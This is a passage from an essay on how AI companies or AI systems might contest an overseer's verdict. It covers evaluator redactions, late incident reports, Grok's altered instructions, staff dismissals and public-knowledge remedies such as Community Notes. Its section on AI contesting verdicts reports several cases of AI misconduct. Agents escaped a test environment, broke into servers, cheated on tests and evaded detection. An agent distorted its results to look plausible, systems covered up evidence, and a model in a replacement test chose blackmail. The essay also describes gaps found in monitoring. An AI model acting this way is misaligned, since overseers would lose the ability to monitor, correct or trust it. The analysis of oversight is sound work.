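| Detection | Limit an evaluator's data, or report an incident late | Hide misbehaviour, or behave better during tests |
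| Announcement | Redact the evidence, or bargain over the wording | Alter the records that an evaluator relies on |
| Understanding | Publish a milder account, or change what its chatbot says | Give users a slanted summary |
| Shared expectation | Make critics look isolated | Tell each user that few other people care |
| Action | Offer a better deal to anyone who stays loyal | Persuade users to campaign for it |

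Operators have done several of the things in the middle column, though not always to contest a verdict. Only the entry on detection in the right-hand column has much evidence behind it.

### Incidents that outsiders learn about late

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister thought the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Nobody in Australia could investigate or respond until the government learned of the breach. The delay does not prove that anyone hid it, since a company may take weeks to notice what its agents have done.

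That July, OpenAI disclosed a larger incident in which a group of its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, citing a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of this audit and supplied data on only one week of the episode. The office added that other researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. These are allegations from press reports, which the senator asked OpenAI to address. If they are true, METR could have described that week accurately without knowing how far the problem extended.

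Members of Congress and Parliament have had to ask for basic information about monitoring and reporting. In August the Office of Representative Casar asked OpenAI whether it ran models under evaluation on a separate system that it did not monitor by default. In September the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked the AI minister whether the incident reporting rules were adequate (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)).

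Monitoring may also miss things. In October, an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and found a number of new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had found several at Anthropic in March (METR, *Updates*, 2026).

Tests before release can also leave safety claims unverified. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the AI Security Institute could not verify that the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards worked. Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, and added that companies have no obligation to listen to evaluators.

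Evaluators also face a technical problem that no one intended. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. When test results become unclear, an operator can truthfully say that no measurement proves its model has crossed a limit.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

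METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that a company can agree with an evaluator's conclusions and still withhold most of the evidence for them. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training, and time with its researchers. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

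METR concluded in November that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI itself was the main reason. A company whose AI speeds up AI development may soon be moving too fast for anyone to check.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and say whether its findings depended on what was missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster.

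These redactions were heavier than those in METR's earlier work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which removed nothing important beyond what the report noted. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review but redacted nothing, and that they had changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

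METR has also published criticism, saying in May that an Anthropic report from February did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). The company's control over publication has therefore not prevented unfavourable findings, but readers cannot tell from published reports whether an evaluator softens its language in the hope of being invited back.

#### Two versions of one report

METR also reviewed the risk report that Anthropic had published in August. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up the company's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

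The public statement was consistent with that indicator, since 1.97 is less than 2. But readers would probably have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean well below 2. According to Chan and Huamani, METR judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. An operator can evidently give readers too mild an impression without publishing a false number.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. This was the closest METR came to finding that Anthropic had crossed a limit.

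Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, went further, concluding from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" in its safety policy. The company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.

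Anthropic had told investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic and its critics then agreed that it had met the threshold, but disagreed about whether the acceleration had already happened.

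#### A request from Parliament

The British MP Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not hand over the missing material. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and said the company was still assessing this trade-off.

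Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter also headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish something but does not stop a company from showing it to a committee in confidence. Byrne is right. Withholding the details from the public may reduce risk if publication would help rivals build powerful AI faster, but that argument is much weaker against letting a few legislators read them in private, unless the company expects a leak.

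### What readers can do with a redacted finding

METR's estimate of "about twice" is very uncertain. In its main analysis, a combined benchmark score rose at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. A company could therefore play down the finding by saying that progress might have sped up by only 10%, while an alarmed critic could say that its pace might have nearly tripled, and both statements would be true.

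METR had other evidence for its conclusion, but most readers cannot see it. Brinsa quotes METR as saying that this makes readers rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". An attack on METR's reputation therefore does more damage than it would if everyone could check the evidence.

Suppose a cloud company's director thinks it equally likely that an AI developer has or hasn't crossed a limit, and an evaluator then reports that it has. If the director thinks the evaluator is right 80% of the time, the probability rises to 80%. If a critic persuades the director that the evaluator is right only 60% of the time, it rises only to 60%. A director who could read the evidence might have formed a confident view without trusting the evaluator. The director also has to guess how much other suppliers trust the evaluator, and the critic may have reached them too.

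Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is not independent, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. METR doesn't accept payment from the companies, but they give it access and credits for using their models.

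Gyges wants stronger oversight, but a company could use the same facts to dismiss a finding it disliked. A company that wanted to restrict METR's access could also cite the 2026 theft of one of METR's access keys, although METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

Redaction can also backfire by making people suspect that the hidden evidence is worse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took METR to be implying that the unpublished case was stronger than the public one, and urged Congress to subpoena it. But Anthropic says it removed information that could help competitors, which would include a useful research method whether or not it was alarming. Readers can't tell from the size of the redactions whether the missing evidence would strengthen or weaken the case.

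### Changing what a chatbot tells people

People who don't have time to read an assessment may ask a chatbot what it means, and the chatbot may belong to the company being assessed. Three episodes in 2025 showed how easily xAI, or someone working there, could change what Grok told people.

| 2025 | What happened | xAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| February | Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation | An employee had added this without approval |
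| May | Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions | Someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to its instructions |
| July | New instructions told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and within days it praised Hitler | An update had made it too easily influenced by extremist posts |

Grok receives its instructions as ordinary text along with each question, so changing them takes minutes and affects every user at once. The February change came closest to contesting a verdict, because it added an instruction to disregard a whole category of criticism of Grok's owner.

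The changes were also clumsy enough that users noticed them within hours or days, and xAI reversed them. After the May episode, xAI began publishing Grok's instructions, which makes a repeat easier to spot. But a company can also change a model's answers through training, and published instructions would not reveal that. Owners also do not always get the answers they might want. In January 2026, for example, Grok contradicted many of Musk's followers about the killing of Renee Good.

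Competition between AI companies provides some protection. If one company's chatbot denied that a regulator had fined that company, people could ask rival chatbots, and the denial would look suspicious if several of them contradicted it. Journalists could publish comparisons of the answers, so people who never checked would also hear about the discrepancy. This should work well for matters of record.

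It is less reliable for working out what a finding means. Someone who gets opposite readings of METR's report from two chatbots learns that the matter is in dispute but not which reading is better. Rival chatbots could also leave people unsure which answer others will treat as settled. Many people will ask only the chatbot they normally use. And if a verdict threatened the whole industry, such as a finding that every leading company was moving too fast, those companies would share an interest in playing it down.

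### Staff who might refuse

Employees may learn about a problem before any outside evaluator does, and an AI company would struggle to replace many of them at once. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a public letter asking for protection against retaliation. They wrote that, without effective government oversight, current and former employees were among the few people who could hold the companies accountable (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*).

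#### The October dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team in the autumn of 2026, and the news came out on 1 October. They were Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on that investigation; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager. OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct that clearly broke its rules on handling information, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), but it did not publish specific reasons.

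The three researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI cited how he had communicated with METR, though communicating with METR was his job. Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email, which it had given her for recruiting and she had asked the IT department to remove. Balesni believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking concerns about the company's Astra model to the press and said they feared OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify cutting back METR's work.

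OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The public evidence isn't enough to determine who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle confidential information, and it may have legal or privacy reasons for not giving details. But a company that wanted to discourage contact with evaluators could say the same things.

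The effect on the remaining staff depends only partly on the true reason. An employee who accepts OpenAI's account may still think colleagues have become more afraid to speak, and may therefore expect less support in a future dispute. The researchers' letter could make this worse, because everyone learned from it at once that people were afraid. It could also help by showing frightened employees that others had noticed the same thing.

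#### When staff backed the operator

Employees do not always side with the overseer. In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, but gave no details. The board had legal authority over the company, but almost all the staff signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft, a large investor and OpenAI's cloud supplier, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days and most of the board left, as Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recounts.

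The staff coordinated well because they knew each other, they could see the list of signatures growing, and Microsoft's offer removed most of the risk of resigning. Many also held shares that would have lost value if the company had collapsed. The staff overturned the board's verdict, but similar conditions would have helped them enforce a verdict equally well. The board's silence about its reasons probably contributed to the reversal, since employees had no evidence to weigh against their loyalty to Altman.

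### Users who take a system's side

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Some users had come to treat the older model as a friend or partner, and they protested so strongly that CEO Sam Altman promised within about a day to bring it back for paying customers. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. By then several families had sued the company, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to suicides.

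The protesters were opposing the operator rather than a verdict, since no overseer had ordered the retirement. But their protest suggests what might happen if a regulator ordered a company to withdraw a popular model. The company would already have committed supporters and could tell them that the regulator was taking away something they loved.

People who object to a model's withdrawal may be most of those who post about it, even if they are only a tenth of one percent of users, because people who don't mind have little reason to say anything. A minister who read those posts might conclude that enforcing the order would be very unpopular, even though such a small group could hardly decide an election. Fake accounts could create the same impression, but these users were real and sincere, so removing bots would not correct it.

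OpenAI's second attempt also shows the limits of this kind of support. The protests delayed the retirement by about six months, and many users moved to newer models in that time. A regulator might also weaken opposition by giving people time to switch.

### A small court of suppliers and governments

Myerson's model of autocrats suggests that a verdict may not need mass support, although most worries about fragmented publics assume it does. In the model, leaders need captains to help them fight for control of a country, and the captains take risks now in return for a share of the spoils later. Once a leader has won, any one captain's continued support is worth less than what that captain is owed, so the leader is tempted to cheat, and captains who foresee this won't fight.

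Myerson's solution is a court in the older sense, a place where a leader's supporters meet and hear each other's complaints. If the leader cheats one supporter, the others find out and withdraw their support together. The leader benefits from setting up such a court, even though it could bring the leader down, because supporters won't believe the leader's promises without one.

An AI company also depends on a small number of powerful supporters: cloud providers, chip suppliers, investors and a few governments whose permission it needs. Suppose a company would gain 35 by ignoring a verdict, but would lose 10 for each of its five suppliers that left. If each supplier learns of the defiance separately and only one leaves, the company still gains 25. If four leave together, it loses 5 overall and would do better to comply. The suppliers could arrange this in one meeting, whatever the public had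 seen or believed.

A strong reply to the fear that personalized feeds will make AI companies unaccountable is that a dozen directors and ministers can read the same document, ask each other what they intend to do and see who hesitates. Fake accounts would have little influence on this group, and its members' private conversations with AI would matter less if they also talked to one another.

But small groups are also easier to buy off. In the example, the company needs only two suppliers to stay, because losing the other three costs it 30, less than the 35 it gains. It can offer those two better terms, and they may pick up the business that the others gave up. Weingast's sovereign uses the same divide-and-conquer strategy. Meeting to talk prevents this only if the suppliers care about more than this one contract. Myerson's captains have a reason to defend each other, because a leader who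 cheats one may cheat the next. But a cloud supplier may see no such threat in a company that ignores a safety finding.

Amazon and Google both sell computing power to Anthropic and own stakes in it, so cutting it off would reduce the value of their investments. Governments may also hold back if they think a rival country would gain from a pause. In a question to the British government, Reed mentioned proposals to let the US government temporarily halt AI development on safety grounds. That power would reduce the need for suppliers to organize themselves, but only if the government was willing to use it.

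The members of a small court also depend on others for information. In Myerson's model, the captains know when the leader has cheated them, but a cloud supplier can't tell from its own records whether a customer's model has crossed a safety threshold. It relies on evaluators, regulators and the customer's staff to find out. Losing three employees who know how the monitoring works, or having most of an evaluator's evidence redacted, could therefore matter more to a small court than a million misleading posts.

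### An AI that contests a verdict for itself

Operators have long tried to discredit their critics, so an AI company that contested a verdict on its system would be following many precedents. It is much less clear whether an AI system would contest a verdict for its own purposes.

The best evidence concerns agents avoiding detection. Senator Blumenthal wrote in a letter, drawing partly on METR's investigation, that the agents in the Hugging Face incident were looking for ways to cheat on performance tests and worked together to avoid being caught. They hid from oversight, apparently to succeed at a task rather than to protect themselves from a judgment about their conduct.

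URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of METR's report on the four companies, describes an agent that cheated and then widened a confidence interval so that its result would "look plausible" to a human reviewer. METR did not observe long-term power-seeking goals in AI systems at any of the companies, in training or in use, but acknowledged predictable gaps in monitoring. The assessment ended in March, months before the Hugging Face incident became public. In October METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect the tools that record their actions as carefully as other critical security systems.

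AI systems have come closer to arguing for their own survival in laboratory tests. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a test in which the model played an assistant at a fictional company that was about to replace it. When the scenario allowed, the model tended to email pleas to the people in charge. When it had few options besides accepting replacement or blackmailing an engineer, it often chose blackmail. METR attributes hostile behaviour in such artificial scenarios to the incentives that researchers build into them. This is a reason not to expect the same behaviour in ordinary use, though a real verdict against a model might create similar incentives.

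None of this involves an AI persuading a public, not even the protests over GPT-4o, whose defenders had spent months talking to it. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) collects cases of users, many of them talking to GPT-4o, who posted manifestos for AI rights that their chatbots seemed to have helped write. But a model that tends to agree with people will also help them argue that it should continue to exist, so the cases don't show that GPT-4o had a plan to protect itself. They also don't show that it caused the later protests.

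An AI acting for itself would face an obstacle that its operator doesn't, because the operator can usually change the AI's instructions, retrain it or shut it down. An operator that accepts the verdict becomes the overseer's most useful ally. The AI would have to escape the operator's notice or win the operator over, perhaps through users whose business the operator wants to keep.

It may also be hard to tell who is contesting a verdict. If a chatbot gave slanted answers about a finding against its developer, the cause could be an instruction, a side effect of training, an employee acting alone or a goal of the model's own. An operator could blame the model for answers the operator had requested, or could be wrong about its own system. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it disclosed that the model was "less monitorable" than its predecessors, according to Blumenthal's letter.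 Investigators who can't follow a model's reasoning will find it harder to establish whether the operator or the model was responsible for a misleading answer.

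## Ways to make a verdict publicly known

A party that contests a verdict benefits if people are unsure what the overseer found, whether the finding is right, or who else accepts it. Platforms and overseers can reduce this uncertainty in several ways, most of which help more people see the verdict or believe it. Few show people that others have seen it too, although joint action depends on this knowledge when people would lose out by acting alone.

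### Notes that opponents agree on

Community Notes, X's system of volunteer corrections, is a well-studied attempt to show readers something that opposing sides accept. X selects notes that people who usually disagree with one another rate as helpful, a method called bridging. If X simply counted votes, the larger side could choose every note.

Volunteers rate a note 1 (helpful), 0.5 (somewhat helpful) or 0 (not helpful). Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the equation that X's main algorithm fits to these ratings:

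predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

Here μ is the general level of all ratings, and iᵤ is how generous the rater tends to be. The terms fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on the same scale of viewpoints. The algorithm works out these positions from the ratings, and in practice they closely match the political left and right. The term iₙ measures how helpful people find the note after allowing for raters' generosity and politics. To appear, a note normally needs an iₙ of at least 0.40 and an fₙ between −0.5 and 0.5, and must pass some other checks. X has also added models that can publish notes by other routes.

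Suppose μ + iᵤ is 0.4 for every rater, and fᵤ is −0.8 for left-leaning raters and +0.8 for right-leaning ones. Ninety right-leaning raters call a note helpful and ten left-leaning raters call it unhelpful, so it would win 90% support in a vote. But the model fits these ratings exactly with an iₙ of 0.1 and an fₙ of 0.625, since it predicts 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 for right-leaning raters and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 for left-leaning ones. The note stays hidden because its iₙ is too low. If all 100 raters had called it helpful, iₙ would have been 0.6 and fₙ zero, and the note could have appeared.

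The algorithm also marks down notes with few ratings, in effect by adding about nine imaginary raters who saw no merit in the note. A note whose iₙ would otherwise be 0.6 therefore needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40, and one at 0.5 needs 36. A favourable rating can even push a note back below 0.40. If a very generous rater, with a μ + iᵤ of 0.7, calls a note helpful, the rating counts as only 0.3 in an average that has to stay above 0.40.

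Readers can learn more from a note that appears on a post than from an ordinary fact-check. Everyone who sees the post sees the note, and anyone who knows how the system works can infer that raters from both sides approved of it. Their approval is some evidence of what other people accept, although the raters are volunteers and may not resemble the public.

Community notes are least useful for politically divisive verdicts, where they are most needed. According to Fortune (2025), researchers have long cautioned that notes work best where there is already broad consensus. Raters on both sides may agree that a quotation from a judgment is fake, but if a post calls the judges corrupt, ratings will probably split by party and no note will appear. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* explains that a note can collect dozens of ratings, most of them favourable, and still remain hidden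 because the support came mainly from one side. Readers of the post then can't tell whether anyone tried to correct it.

### Accurate notes that arrive late

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, describe the system in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They cite one study that found 97% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, and another that found reposts fell by 46% once a post had a note. Vaccines are a favourable test because raters can check a note against established medical sources, whereas they have no such source for a new and disputed verdict.

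Notes also come late, appearing 26 hours after the post on average, according to research cited by Laprevotte. The same research shows that about 80% of a post's engagement has historically happened before its note becomes visible. If reposts follow the same pattern, a 46% cut in the remaining fifth would reduce total reposts by only about 9%. Faster writing would remove part of the delay. For health posts, *Better with Experience* (2026) found that it typically took six to seven hours for someone to write a note and about as long again for raters to reach a decision on it.

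Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes, which volunteers rate the same way they rate human notes. R Street examined the first seven months and found that X showed AI notes about twice as often as human ones. Li and Bakker (*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, 2026) ran their own AI note writer for three months and found that X showed its notes less often than human notes on the same posts.

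| Notes | Period | Share shown to the public |
|---|---|---|
| All notes on X (Laprevotte) | November 2025 – August 2026 | 10.7% |
| AI notes (R Street Institute) | September 2025 – March 2026 | 18.0% |
| Human notes (R Street Institute) | September 2025 – March 2026 | 8.9% |
| AI notes (Li and Bakker) | November 2025 – January 2026 | 13.1% |
| Human notes, same posts (Li and Bakker) | November 2025 – January 2026 | 18.0% |

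The two results are compatible. AI writers are allowed to work only on posts that users have already flagged, and their success rate in R Street's comparison is higher because those posts are more likely to need a note. On the same posts, Li and Bakker's AI notes usually came later than the human ones and collected fewer ratings, with a median of 22 compared with 51. Raters scored the AI notes higher on the scale from 0 to 1, by about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones.

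AI now writes about half of the notes readers see. Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. By June, SpaceXAI's own AI writer wrote 52% of visible notes, according to Miller and colleagues. This AI writer seems to have added to human work more than it replaced it, since 42% of the posts with a visible note had no note from a human.

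This creates a conflict of interest if the verdict is against X or its owner. Volunteers still decide which notes appear, and X publishes the ratings and the algorithm, so outsiders could detect crude interference. But volunteers can only rate notes that have been written, and SpaceXAI's writer chooses posts partly by predicting which notes will succeed. It also sometimes deletes its own notes after only three ratings if it predicts they will fail. This saves volunteers' time on ordinary falsehoods, but on a disputed verdict the writer might delete an accurate note before the other side has seen it.

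### Labels that show who agrees

Community Notes shows agreement only indirectly, by displaying a correction. *Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025), also known as *Community by Design*, proposes that platforms show it openly. Each post would carry a label naming a community that widely accepts it or is divided over it, such as "Americans agree on" or "Americans are debating". Clicking on a "debating" label would open a summary of the main arguments. A Republican might learn from the labels that most Republicans accept a post that the country as a whole is divided over.

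The platform would identify communities from the groups people join and from clusters of people who react similarly to posts. It would also give a post similar prominence in the feeds of all equally committed members. A nurse who saw a report of a ruling labelled as accepted among nurses could then infer that other nurses were seeing the same report and label. This remedy addresses second-order beliefs more directly than any of the other remedies for platforms.

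Weyl and colleagues aim for common p-belief, which allows some doubt at every level of "she knows that he knows", because they consider literal common knowledge an "absurdly stringent" standard. No one running a platform can be certain that every nurse opened the app. They prefer common p-belief to requiring only a fixed number of levels, because Rubinstein's email game showed how that can fail.

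The paper also assumes that a divided community's common belief is weaker than its average member's belief, because the least convinced people act as a "weakest link". This is reasonable if nearly everyone has to act. If only half the public has to act, a doubtful fifth need not stop the others, as long as the others know that only a fifth are doubtful. The proposed labels would not show this, because a verdict that 51% of people accept and one that 75% accept might both appear as something "Americans are debating". Someone who will act only if 60% accept the verdict needs to be able to tell these apart, so a percentage would help more than a handshake icon.

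Another difficulty is that the ranking formula could show a popular attack on a verdict as prominently as the verdict itself. The formula multiplies a community's interest in a post by the higher of two scores, one for uniting the community and one for representing one side of a debate. This would be fair to the critics but would do little to help people converge. Communities could also pay to give more weight to content they value, so an operator with money and loyal users might buy those users a larger place in the debate.

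Weyl and colleagues call the design speculative and untested. They suggest that platforms test the labels on some users and measure whether those users become more accurate about what other groups think (their second-order beliefs).

### Proof that a document is genuine

Labels of agreement don't help much if people think the verdict or its evidence is a forgery. Content provenance systems address this with digital signatures. Under a standard called C2PA, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others developed, a camera or editing program attaches a signed record of where a file came from and any changes made to it. The signature depends on the file's exact contents, so it no longer matches if someone alters even one pixel. A court can sign the text of a judgment the same way with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

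A valid signature shows who issued a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that its contents are true. Many apps remove the provenance record when people upload a picture, and screenshots don't include it, so a missing record proves little. Labels on AI-generated material can also be missing. A company may label everything its chatbot produces, but someone running a swarm on their own model can leave the labels off, and readers used to seeing labels may take the unlabelled posts for human ones.

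Signatures would be most useful against false claims of forgery. In the liar's dividend experiments, such claims worked better against written reports than against video, and evaluators of AI systems rely heavily on written logs. If a machine outside the operator's control signed each log entry as it was made, neither the operator nor the AI could later alter the log undetected, and the operator would find it harder to accuse the evaluator of inventing it.

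A signature can prove who issued a document, but few of the disputes in earlier sections were about that. Segregationists in Little Rock knew that *Brown* was a real decision. Anthropic and METR agreed on which words Anthropic had published and disagreed only about whether "not yet by a factor of 2" gave readers a fair impression. A signature can't settle what a finding means or who should act on it. Someone contesting a ruling could even circulate a genuine, signed paragraph from a dissenting judge to make the ruling look weaker than it is.

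Provenance information mainly changes what each reader believes. A reader who checks a judgment's signature on a phone learns that the judgment is authentic, but not whether anyone else has checked. A badge that every reader can see beside the document would do slightly more to create common knowledge, if people understood what it meant.

### Designing the verdict itself

An overseer has little control over feeds and labels, but it can usually decide when to publish a verdict, where, and in what words.

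#### A known time and several outlets

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics announces the dates of its monthly jobs report well in advance and normally publishes at 8:30 in the morning. Investors and journalists therefore know when everyone else is getting the report, and officials can't quietly hold back bad figures. But the schedule doesn't protect the bureau's reputation. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed its head, Erika McEntarfer, within hours of a weak report and said without evidence that someone had rigged the numbers.

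Publishing a verdict through rival outlets at once can make the audience larger and its size easier to guess. In British general elections, the BBC, ITV and Sky jointly commission an exit poll and announce it together at 10 pm, when voting ends. Viewers of each channel know that viewers of the others are seeing the same forecast. People who distrust one broadcaster can also hear the forecast from a competitor.

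The Panama Papers, a leak about offshore companies, show how simultaneous release can increase an accusation's effect. More than 100 news organizations began publishing stories from the leak on 3 April 2016. The next day a large crowd gathered outside Iceland's parliament to demand the resignation of the prime minister, whose family's offshore company appeared in the files, and a day later he stepped aside. But Iceland is small, so many of its people could reach the square, and many others named in the leak suffered no obvious consequences.

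A single outlet can be enough to make a verdict publicly known if people are watching it. Liberal Currents' *Forming an Opposition Media Bloc in the Network Era* describes how Peru's government bribed the main television stations in the 1990s but not one with a small audience. In 2000 that station showed a video of the intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, bribing a politician, and President Alberto Fujimori was out of office within about ten weeks.

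The right outlet may also be one with a small, specialized audience. Liberal Currents argues that a legal trade publication or conference could do more than CNN to help law firms resist government pressure together. Lawyers in a conference hall can see one another listening, while newspaper readers can't assume that others have read the same article. When a verdict depends on a few hundred officials or suppliers, a meeting may work better than a national broadcast.

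#### A plain finding with its evidence

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving "about twice" as fast, but readers had to decide for themselves whether this was too fast. People who agree on the estimate may disagree about that. If the evaluator sets a limit beforehand and reports only whether the company has crossed it, readers have a single claim to accept or reject, and they can more easily guess what others took from the report.

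A yes-or-no verdict hides uncertainty. If an evaluator announces a firm "yes" on weak evidence and then has to retract it, it will find it harder to coordinate people next time. It can reduce this risk by stating the finding plainly at the start and publishing the full evidence with it. Experts can then check the reasoning while everyone else works from the same short answer.

Published evidence may fail to convince many people. Brazil's voting machines print their totals, and officials post them at polling stations so that any party can add them up. Many Brazilians still believed that fraud had affected the 2026 result. Publishing evidence also can't make it safe to defy a government. After Venezuela's election in July 2024, the opposition collected and published tally sheets from more than four fifths of the voting machines, which showed Edmundo González beating President Nicolás Maduro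 by about two to one. The army stood by Maduro, and he began another term the following January.

#### Consequences agreed beforehand

People have less need to guess how others will respond to a verdict if a law or contract already specifies what happens next. For example, US stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, so traders don't have to persuade each other to pause. This happened four times in March 2020.

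South Korea's constitution did something similar by making the National Assembly's vote against martial law binding on the president. When the Assembly voted in December 2024, soldiers and officials did not have to work out what the vote meant, because the rule had been in the constitution for decades. The vote was therefore more important than Liberal Currents suggests in calling it "largely symbolic".

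Election law relies on the same idea. In 2022 the US Congress tightened the rules for counting presidential votes. A governor, or another official whom state law has already named, must certify each state's result by a fixed date. An objection in Congress now needs the support of a fifth of each chamber; one member of each used to be enough. A legal duty to certify also gives officials a personal reason to comply. In June 2022 the commissioners of Otero County, New Mexico, refused to certify a primary election because they distrusted the voting machines. The state's supreme court ordered them to certify it, and two of the three complied on the day of the deadline.

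An AI company's suppliers could make a comparable arrangement by contract. In the earlier example of a company with five suppliers, defying a verdict is no longer worthwhile for the company once four of them leave. If those four have contracts that suspend service when a named evaluator finds against the company, none has to guess what the others will do. The first supplier to sign might lose customers to the rest, but a clause that takes effect only when four have signed would remove most of that risk. Competition law may forbid rival suppliers from arranging this among themselves, in which case a regulator would have to require the clause.

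The US Constitution had a condition of this kind, because it took effect only after nine of the thirteen states ratified it. Liberal Currents describes how Edmund Randolph refused to sign it in Philadelphia but later voted for it in Virginia. By then the union was almost certain to go ahead, and he preferred that Virginia join it.

Automatic consequences can depend on the wrong measurement. American regulators must normally take over a bank within 90 days of its capital falling to a critically low level, but Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalized shortly before it collapsed in a run in March 2023. Automatic consequences can also make an overseer reluctant to announce a finding. American law restricts aid to a country whose military has overthrown an elected leader in a coup. When Egypt's army removed President Mohamed Morsi in July 2013, the Obama administration decided it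 did not have to say whether this was a coup, and so avoided triggering the restriction. An evaluator whose finding would shut down a large company might feel similar pressure to say nothing.

### The same channel can carry a false verdict

A channel that makes a true verdict common knowledge can do the same for a false one. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, whose work Liberal Currents discusses, found that military plotters use broadcasts to convince other officers that their coup has already succeeded. Officers who believe the rest will go along have good reason to join, which makes the claim come true. A false verdict spread this way is more dangerous than ordinary misinformation, because people who privately doubt it may still act on it if they expect everyone else to.

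Weyl and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They cite evidence that the Nazi party consolidated power faster in parts of Germany with more social capital, meaning the ties and habits of trust that help people act together.

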